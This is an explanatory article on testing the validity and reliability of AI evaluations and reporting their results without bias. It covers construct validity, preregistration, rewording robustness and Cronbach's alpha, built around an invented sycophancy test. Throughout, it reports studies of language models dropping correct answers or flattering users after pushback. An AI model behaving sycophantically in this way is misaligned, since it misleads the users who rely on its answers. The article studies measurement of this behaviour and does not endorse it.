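# Testing the validity of AI evaluations and reporting their results without bias

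## What is being tested, and what counts as a biased report

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, scores what it does, and uses the scores to support a statement about it, such as that it solves olympiad mathematics or rarely misleads its users. Developers, researchers and governments rely on such statements. A statement may be unreliable if the test measures something other than the quality in its name, or if the report makes the result look larger or smaller than it was. Most of the methods for checking the test come from psychology, where people have argued for about a century over how to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

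The construct is the quality that evaluators want to measure, such as honesty or skill at mathematics. An item is one question, task or scenario. The grader is the person, program or language model that scores each response. The instrument is the items, prompts, settings, grader and scoring rule that together turn a model's behaviour into a score.

### An invented test

In an invented test, with invented numbers, a language model has answered 200 factual questions correctly. After each answer, a user objects without giving a reason ("I don't think that's right"). The model replies again, and a grader records whether it has dropped its correct answer. It does so in 40 of the 200 cases, or 20%. The test's makers say it measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

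Real tests look much like this. SycEval, for example, uses scripted objections of four strengths, from a bare "are you sure" to a fabricated citation, and records whether the model's answer changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval and identified several of the faults described below.

### From construct to published claim

Getting from the word "sycophancy" to the figure of 20% takes several steps, and an error can enter at any of them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the early steps into four levels, which they adapt from political science: the loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the measurements they produce. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between these levels. Salaudeen, Reuel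 and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, cover the later steps, from the measurement to its interpretation and then to the published claim.

Bias can enter before anyone has written a test item, because researchers define sycophancy in different ways. Gupta and colleagues define it as abandoning a correct answer because of the user's pushback rather than any new evidence in it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines it as offering more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it, and also rates flattery on a scale from 1 to 9. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from how people perceive a chatbot when they read its conversations. A model could hold firm on all 200 factual questions and still flatter everyone who shows it a business plan. *PARROT* (2025) provides some evidence that these behaviours vary separately. It reports that the four sub-tests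 of another benchmark, Syco-bench, correlate with one another below 0.3. Two tests that correlate at 0.3 share only 9% of their variance (0.3 squared), so a model's result on one is a poor predictor of its result on another.

The items in the invented test are all factual questions with a known answer, so they cover only part of the construct. The responses also depend on settings that seem unrelated to sycophancy. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, but an evaluator can switch this off and take the most likely reply every time. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model abandons its answer on 20% of random draws, its most likely reply is still to keep the answer, so switching off the randomness reduces the measured rate to zero. If the invented model behaved like that on every question, the count would drop from 40 to 0 with no change in the model.

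The position of a formatting instruction can matter too. When Gupta and colleagues moved the request to answer with a letter only out of the user's objection and into the original question, caving rose by 19.0 percentage points in one small model and fell by 7.8 points in another, on the same 36 items. (The two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording, and the authors rest their case on the difference between the models, not on either shift alone.)

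The grader then has to decide what counts as giving way. "You may be right, though I still get 1912" could be counted either way. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 free-form responses without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The grader's agreement with the human majority was 0.70 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The people's average agreement with each other was 0.63. These results are reassuring about the grader, but they suggest that the category is not sharply defined.

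Combining verdicts into a single score also involves a choice. SycEval counts both changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right, and *PARROT* reports SycEval's overall rate as about 58%, mostly changes from wrong to right. A reader who sees only the 58% could easily think it measures how often models abandon correct answers. The invented test avoids this problem because the model always starts from a correct answer.

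The last step is to make a claim from the result. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It takes only a short inference to conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. The conclusion that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs further evidence, which other tests might supply. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes the common failure at this step: companies test on narrow tasks and then announce broad abilities, so even a rigorous benchmark can mislead. For the invented test, the claim "the model dropped a correct answer in 40 of 200 conversations of this form" needs almost no inference, while "the model tells users what they want to hear a fifth of the time" is justified only if every earlier step is sound.

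### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores stay when someone repeats the measurement under different conditions that should not affect them. Validity is how well evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine a coding benchmark with a split-half reliability of 0.95, which means that models' scores on one half of the items agree almost perfectly with their scores on the other half. But the items turn out to come from a popular programming tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on it. The benchmark very consistently measures memory of particular solutions. Truong and Koyejo compare it to a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg no matter who steps on it.

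The invented test could fail in the same way. Repeated runs might all score close to 40, but the model may be changing those 40 answers because it was never sure of them. Reconsidering a lucky guess when somebody doubts it isn't obviously an attempt to please. Adding more questions would not help, since an error that pushes every item the same way doesn't average out. A valid test does still need to be reliable, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on a review of 445 benchmark articles, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

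Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) and Salaudeen and colleagues use much the same headings for most of them:

- Content evidence shows that the items cover the whole construct and not just the part that is easy to test.
- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently.
- Discriminant evidence is a weak relation to measures of something else, which for the invented test would include plain uncertainty about the answer.
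- Criterion evidence shows that the score goes with, or predicts, an outcome outside the test, such as how often the model drops correct answers in ordinary use.
- Internal validity means that a difference between two conditions comes from the feature the evaluators set out to vary, and not from something that changed along with it.
- External validity means that the result carries over to other settings, wordings and users.

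SycEval shows how internal validity can fail unnoticed. It found that models gave in to an objection more often when it came before their answer than when it came after (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics questions), and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weakest levels of objection, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that named one too, and found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points. When early and late objections were matched on naming an answer, models gave in less often to the early ones in three of the five conditions, the reverse of SycEval's finding.

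It is unclear how much of SycEval's own gap this explains, because the published figures pool all four strengths and come from proprietary models, whereas the audit used small open-weight ones. The result is directly relevant to the invented test, whose user objects without naming an alternative. The test's 20% rate might well be higher if the user proposed a specific wrong answer.

### Where the ideas come from, and a disagreement about validity

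Psychologists once judged a test mainly by its correlation with some outside criterion, such as later grades. This works badly for a quality like anxiety, which has no agreed criterion. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association studied what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

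In their example, a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone can't show whether the test measures proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, then anxiety becomes a good explanation and ambition a poor one. On this account, people build the case for a test from many findings, and findings of no correlation matter as much as the others.

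Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test can fail by agreeing too well with tests of other things. In one case they reanalysed, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with parts of a mental alertness test at up to .48, which left little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate quality. They also put reliability and validity on one continuum, defining reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between two very different ones.

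Researchers disagree about what validity is. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that it is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view, validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. It changes as evidence comes in, and it includes the social consequences of using the test. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh object that this confuses whether a test is valid with whether we know that it is. They argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true, even if nobody has shown it, and that gathering the evidence is a separate activity, validation. Their paper *The concept of validity* is stricter, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause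 differences in the scores.

Salaudeen and colleagues side largely with Messick, since the same benchmark can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. Borsboom's version is still useful because it makes researchers ask whether there is a single thing to measure. If the low correlations among Syco-bench's sub-tests hold up, there may be no single attribute called sycophancy, in which case no test could be valid for it in Borsboom's sense. In practice, both views support giving the invented test a narrower name, such as "dropping correct answers after a bare objection".

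### When a report is biased

A report is biased if it would leave a careful reader's estimate too high or too low on average. If *θ* is the true value of whatever the claim is about and *R* is the estimate that a careful reader takes away, the bias is E[*R*] − *θ*, where E is the average over many repetitions of the whole process, from choosing the items to publishing the text. With a different 200 questions, the invented test might have produced 35 cases or 46. A report of either count would miss the true rate a little, but such errors fall on both sides and cancel out on average, so they don't bias the report.

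A careful reader here reads everything, including the methods and limitations, and takes words in their ordinary sense, so a faulty instrument doesn't always lead to a biased report. Suppose the model in the invented test gave way 50 times and the grader missed 10 of them. A report of "20%" is then 5 points too low. If the report adds that the grader misses one case in five and raises no false alarms, the reader can divide 40 by 0.8 to get 50 cases, or the true 25%. Suppose instead that the grader counted 10 polite acknowledgements as giving way. The true figure is then 30 cases, or 15%, and "20%" on its own is 5 points too high.

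Messick describes the same two directions in human testing. Irrelevant difficulty, such as hard prose in a history exam, makes scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, such as a passage that some pupils already know, makes them too high. Selection and wording can bias a report even when every number in it is correct, for instance if it leaves out a second run or calls 40 cases in 200 "isolated". A hedge that marks real doubt does not bias a report. Under the definition, a report can be biased even if nobody intended it.

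Most warnings about AI evaluations, including Stanford HAI's, are about overstatement. That emphasis is reasonable for claims about capability, which sellers have an obvious interest in exaggerating. But Salaudeen and colleagues also caution against discarding a measurement because it doesn't support the most ambitious claim, when it would support a more modest one. A report that dismisses a sound result this way also biases its readers, by leading them to conclude too little from it.

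Whether a high or low score is favourable depends on who is reading. A high score on a test of skill at finding software vulnerabilities helps a developer sell the model as capable but weakens the developer's claim that it is safe to release. The law can sharpen this conflict. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher class have considerably more obligations. In the invented test, the developer would presumably prefer fewer than 40 cases, while a researcher writing a paper about a new failure in chatbots might prefer more. An evaluator who rechecks only the unwelcome results will remove the errors that went against their wishes and keep the others, which biases the report even if every check is honest.

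## Stating the claim and the analysis before the test is run

Evaluators can guard against rechecking only the unwelcome results by deciding in advance what they will measure, how they will score it, and which results would count against their claim. This takes some discipline with language models, because rerunning a test in a slightly different form costs almost nothing. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on people's estimates. The versions differed in such things as the model, the wording of its standing instructions, and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

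### Current practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how much of this groundwork benchmark makers do. (A benchmark is a published set of items with a scoring rule, which many people run on many models.) They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each article, a reviewer filled in a 21-question form about the phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), the task, the metric and the claims.

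Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other articles could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

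Asked whether an article's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, the reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. This is only somewhat reassuring, since almost any claim can fit within a vague definition.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the articles independently, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a version of kappa. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends in 2024.

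From these findings Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what falls outside it, and measure any sub-components separately.
2. Measure only the phenomenon. If the test demands a strict answer format, for instance, check separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, say so, and compare results on the old and new versions.
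5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon, including its relevance to real uses.

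They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on the checklist. They suggest that benchmark authors print the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any items they skipped.

### The steps in order

*Best Practice*, a 2026 set of guidelines from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators write down why they are running the test before they write the definition. The purpose affects every later choice. For example, a firm that wants a hiring tool to catch every strong candidate needs a different measure of success from a firm that wants to screen out weak ones.

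The evaluators then define the construct. The guidelines follow the first recommendation of Bean and colleagues almost word for word: give a precise operational definition, state its scope and exclusions, and identify sub-components. An operational definition is specific enough that a stranger would know what to observe. One example is "withdrawing a correct answer after a user objects without giving a reason", which meets this standard where "telling users what they want to hear" does not. This definition excludes flattery, agreement with a user's opinions, and changes of mind when the user offers evidence. Writing down the exclusions makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the score covers them.

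The guidelines contribute most in their third step, which is to ask whether the evaluation measures the construct. Evaluators should decide whether they want to measure an abstract concept or predict an outcome in the world. If they borrow an existing benchmark, they should record whether it measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts the outcome of interest. If the makers of the invented sycophancy test wanted to know how often real users talk the model out of correct answers, they would need to compare its results with real conversations. If they wanted to measure a general disposition to please, they would need the convergent and discriminant tests described in a later section.

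The International Network also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Its document deals mainly with tests of capability and explicitly leaves out tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Sycophancy is a propensity, but the three steps seem to apply to both kinds of test.

Once they have a definition, evaluators can write the exact claim the score is meant to support, preferably in one sentence that names the model, the kind of item and the conditions. Bean and colleagues show why the wording matters with GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. Its makers also describe it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", but the support for that claim is much less clear because the problems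 also test reading comprehension.

The next step is to justify the choice of items, because content validity, or how fully the items cover the construct, depends largely on how evaluators pick them from the much larger set they could have used. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range.

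Choosing test questions for convenience can distort the results in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from these problems would not predict how well models handle larger numbers.

The evaluators then choose the analysis and the metric, which is the rule for turning graded responses into a score. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and makes ten independent attempts at each. Its expected average success rate is 20%, but if the metric counts a task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The average suits a question about everyday reliability, and the second metric suits a question about whether a determined user could get the model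 to do something at all. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the scores can pick whichever gives the result they prefer.

Last, the evaluators write down which results would count against the claim and which would instead show that the instrument is faulty. Otherwise, they can blame any disappointing result on a fault. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) decided in advance to discard a model's results for a task if more than half of its outputs were unusable, for instance because they contained no recognisable answer. This rule excluded Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the six models they then tested, from one of their two tasks. Its failure to answer in the right form was not evidence either way about the question they were studying.

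### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan of an evaluation and its analysis before collecting the data. This makes the plan more convincing, because other people can see that it came first. Preregistration is standard in clinical trials and increasingly common in psychology. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turns it into a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations.

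In phase 1, evaluators set out their purpose and technical objectives and assess their resources. In phase 2, they compare the available methods, justify the one they choose and specify the analysis. In phase 3, they turn these decisions into a project plan and file it in a time-stamped repository. They may publish the plan or show it only to chosen reviewers. In phase 4, they collect data, starting with a pilot. In phase 5, they carry out the planned analysis, test its assumptions and investigate anything unexpected. In phase 6, they draw conclusions and complete the registration by filing the final report alongside the original plan, explaining every departure from it.

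The protocol allows departures, and evaluators can return to an earlier phase if something goes wrong. What it rules out is changing the plan silently. If a plan lists five benchmarks and the report covers three, a reader can ask what happened to the other two, whereas without the plan the reader wouldn't know that there had been five. Carro and colleagues note that the reports that leading developers publish with new models say very little about whether the developer also ran tests that it left out. (A later section takes up the evidence that selective reporting happens.)

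In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in ordinary use. They took real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They predicted in advance that these forecasts would beat two simpler methods. One assumed that the previous model's rates would continue, and the other extrapolated from tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

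They registered the plan on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they amended it with forecasts from an improved simulation. After looking at the outcomes, they found errors in their registered figures for both simpler methods. For one method, they had entered a rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors favoured the new method. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the new method had no real advantage.

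| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Amended plan of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure in the right-hand column, 0.047, counts as a success by the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues write that nobody should call it confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They also write that the results don't support the other prediction. A reader who saw only the final figures would have had no reason to discount the 0.047.

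Preregistration doesn't make a poor test valid, even if the evaluator follows the plan faithfully. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, says that preregistration doesn't guarantee construct validity, though it may help authors notice when they are drifting from what they meant to measure.

Few benchmark makers seem to preregister. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, the preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered by a documentation scheme called Evaluation Cards. The page's author is building a tool for such commitments and so has an interest in showing that they are missing, and an empty field may only mean that nobody recorded a plan. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice. In its version, evaluators write, review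 and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

### Exploration and fast-changing models

Many evaluators would object that their work is exploratory. Nobody knows beforehand what a new model will do, and some of the most important findings have come from behaviour no one was looking for. Models also change so quickly that a careful plan may be out of date before anyone carries it out. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

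Vaccaro's answer to Horton seems right that cheap experiments increase the need to commit in advance, because they make it easy to keep trying until something works. The point about exploration deserves more sympathy, but it is a reason to label exploratory findings as such and then test them on items nobody has examined.

Suppose the makers of the invented test look through their 40 dropped answers for patterns, sorting the questions in 20 different ways: by subject, by length, by whether the answer is a date, and so on. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So if they find that the model drops its answer more often on date questions, they could reasonably report that as a lead. To treat it as a result, they would need to predict it and then check it on fresh questions.

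*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models make sign errors in mathematics, followed this procedure. The researchers explored one part of their data freely. Before running anything on the held-out part, they froze a document for each model containing their predictions, with a numerical pass mark for each one they meant to confirm. They used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones. They also disclosed the one change they made after a freeze, which was to withdraw a pass mark.

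The International Network recommends a similar separation when evaluators adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported score, with no overlap. It calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Evaluators can also register in advance how they will respond to a pilot's results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers plan to switch to harder items from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

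Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers who use language models to label data register their whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. Because new models come out so often, the median wait would have been 10.3 days for a researcher who registered on a random day in the period Thomas and colleagues studied.

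They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. One was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and the other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. They counted the combinations of prompt and settings that produced a false finding on one model, then checked whether each combination also produced it on the next model. The false finding did not recur in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries. In their own preregistered run, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared.

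Much of the benefit in the diary figure may come from running the test again, and less from using a new model. Each model judged 100 pairs of days, and a false finding meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time when the true figure was about 50%. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of runs, so about 69% of its false findings would disappear on a second run of the same model. The proposal also doesn't help an evaluator who has to report on one particular model before its release, and who needs held-back items instead.

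A harder problem is that researchers could run everything in private, keep the version that worked, and then register it as new. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but a dishonest researcher could lie. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers can make this kind of cheating harder by requiring even small changes to a public plan, because the finished results would no longer fit it. These measures make cheating more difficult but do not prevent it.

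Carro and colleagues also concede that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They think it is most valuable when people will use the results as evidence, as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. This distinction seems sensible, although evaluations before a model's release may well be both urgent and important.

### A plan for the invented test

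The makers of the invented test could have lodged this plan before collecting their 200 conversations.

| Part of the plan | What the makers write |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To tell the developer how readily users can talk the model out of a correct fact without giving a reason. |
| Construct | Dropping a correct answer after a bare objection. This excludes flattery, agreement with opinions, and changes of mind after the user gives evidence or names another answer. |
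| Claim | On factual questions like these, the model drops correct answers more often after a bare objection than after a neutral request to check. |
| Items | 200 questions that the model has answered correctly, 50 each from history, geography, science and sport, which we draw at random from a larger bank. |
| Metric and analysis | The percentage of answers that the model drops after "I don't think that's right", and the percentage that it drops in a separate conversation after "Please check your answer". We will report both, and the difference. |
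| Prediction | The first percentage will be at least 10 points higher than the second. A smaller difference counts against the claim. |
| Sign of a faulty instrument | The grader misjudges more than one of 20 replies that we have written as clear cases. We will then repair the grader before interpreting any score. |
| Dropping items | We will drop a question only if two people who have not seen the model's second reply agree that the listed answer is wrong or out of date. The next question on a reserve list for the same subject replaces it, and we will report how many we dropped. |

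The prediction could easily fail. The model dropped 40 answers after the objection, so the prediction holds only if it drops 20 or fewer after the neutral request. If it drops 35, most of what looked like sycophancy may be the model's uncertainty about its own answers.

Without the rule for dropping items, the makers could change the score a lot through steps that each seem reasonable. Many factual questions look ambiguous to someone looking for ambiguity. If the makers reread only the 40 questions on which the model gave way and threw out 12 as unclear, the rate would fall from 20% to 14.9% (28 in 188). A researcher hoping for a striking result could instead reread only the other 160 and throw out 12 of those, which would raise the rate to 21.3% (40 in 188). Under the plan, the people who judge a question don't know how the model replied, so they can't favour either result.

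## Testing whether scores are stable

Even if the makers of the invented test follow their plan exactly, they end up with one number, and they need to know how far it would move if they measured again. Psychologists treat an observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average over many imagined repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

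reliability = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Errors come from several places, so evaluators repeat the measurement in several ways and change one thing each time.

| Test | What the evaluators change | Source of error it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Randomness in the model's replies |
| Reworded prompts | The wording, but not the meaning | Dependence on one phrasing |
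| Changed settings | Temperature, answer format or tools | Dependence on one set-up |
| Parallel sets of items | The items, which they draw from the same pool | Luck in which items they drew |
| Internal consistency | Nothing; they compare items within one run | Items that do not go together |

### Runs, wordings and settings

If the makers rerun the invented test, the model might drop 37 answers one day and 43 the next. Wang (2025) calls this variation prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions drawn. Rerunning the same questions shows only prediction noise.

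Evaluators can suppress much of this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* unless evaluators want to study the model at low temperature. Lowering the temperature can lower a score, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of a 20% rate falling to zero. It can also raise one. If a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, its expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at temperature zero.

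To test the effect of wording, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and gave them to 34 models (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*). On average, a model's answer varied with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also did worse on the rewordings. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording and one scored lower. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because it would push scores both ways. The models may have seen the original questions in training, as Lunardi and colleagues suggest, or some of the automatic rewordings may be worse questions.

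The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. But some of these models averaged over 80% while others did no better than guessing, and rewording is unlikely to reverse a gap that size. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the average tau for 15 models across three versions of a summarising prompt was 0.683, so about 84% of pairs kept their order. Most of the changes were among mid-ranked models with similar scores. *MÖVE* recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

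*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure from tests of eight fairly small open-weight models on three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings of each problem. If a problem counts as solved only when the model gets every wording right, scores are on average 74.7 points lower than if any one wording is enough. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 38.2% when it had to get every wording right.

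These are extremes, so they are a poor guide to how far a score would typically move. Phi-4 failed at least one rewording of 59% of the problems it had originally solved. That would happen if each of 20 rewordings had an independent 4.4% chance of breaking a right answer, yet the score on any single rewording would then fall by only about four points. Real failures probably cluster on certain problems, in which case the typical fall is larger. Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

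The choice of prompt also adds uncertainty that the usual error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests that use a language model as grader. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of prompt and grader. Adding test items makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that the particular prompt has shifted.

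A rewording tests reliability only if the test still measures the same construct. In the invented test, "I'm not sure that's correct" could probably replace "I don't think that's right", but "Isn't it 1915?" could not, because it names another answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that naming one has a large effect of its own.

### Parallel sets of items and Cronbach's alpha

To see how much scores depend on the choice of questions, the makers could draw 200 new ones from their bank and repeat the test. If they already have results for several models, they could avoid further testing by dividing the existing questions at random into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them. Each half is shorter and so less reliable than the whole test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this, giving the reliability of the whole test as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between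 the halves. A more general version predicts how adding questions would change reliability. In an example from Truong and Koyejo, a 50-question test with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 comparable questions and 0.94 with 200.

The result of a split-half test depends on how the items happen to fall. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used measure of internal consistency, in effect averages over all the possible splits:

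α = [*M* / (*M* − 1)] × [1 − (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_*M*²) / σ_*X*²]

Here *M* is the number of items, σ₁² is the variance of the models' scores on item 1 (and so on), and σ_*X*² is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1.

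Suppose the makers give the same 200 questions to ten models, and on each question two of the ten drop a correct answer. Each question then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 200 variances add up to 32. If the models' totals have a standard deviation of 20 answers, their variance is 400 and alpha is 0.92. If the makers had picked ten models that were more alike, with a standard deviation of 8, the variance would be 64 and alpha would be 0.50. The questions are the same in both cases, so alpha depends on which models take the test as well as on the test itself.

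Alpha is hard to interpret for AI models. Psychologists usually calculate it from hundreds of unrelated people, but AI evaluators often have a dozen models, several of which are versions of one another trained on much the same data. Ten versions of two models may provide little more information than two respondents. Checks on individual items rest on the same kind of correlation, and for these Truong and Koyejo cite a recommendation to use 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

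A second difficulty is that larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores on law, arithmetic and poetry rise together even though these are different skills. Ai2, a research institute, found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate strongly with general reasoning scores (0.85, where 1 is the strongest possible link) and hardly at all with scores on other safety tests (−0.06). An evaluator who mixed BBQ questions with logic puzzles might well get a high alpha. In the invented test, a high alpha could simply mean that more capable models are surer of their facts.

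Alpha can also stay high when a test has lost much of its information. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered two questionnaires as various people. Alpha for its answers was about .94, within .02 of the human values, although it almost never chose the lowest answer category. The item variances and the variance of the total scores were both roughly half as large as in the human data, which barely changed alpha because it depends only on their ratio. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models' answers to personality tests often have an alpha above 0.8 but agree poorly across parallel forms of the same test.

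A high alpha is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures one thing. A low alpha deserves more attention, though the first thing to check is whether the models were too alike.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The error bar that a score needs depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that a percentage can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

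People occasionally want to know only how accurately a model answers the questions in the benchmark. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public and a list of famous open problems in mathematics. Most evaluators care about accuracy on the wider population of questions, because a model that could answer only the benchmark's 200 questions would rarely be useful.

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the invented test, with 40 dropped answers in 200, it is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the wider population extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 20%, from about 14.5% to 25.5%.

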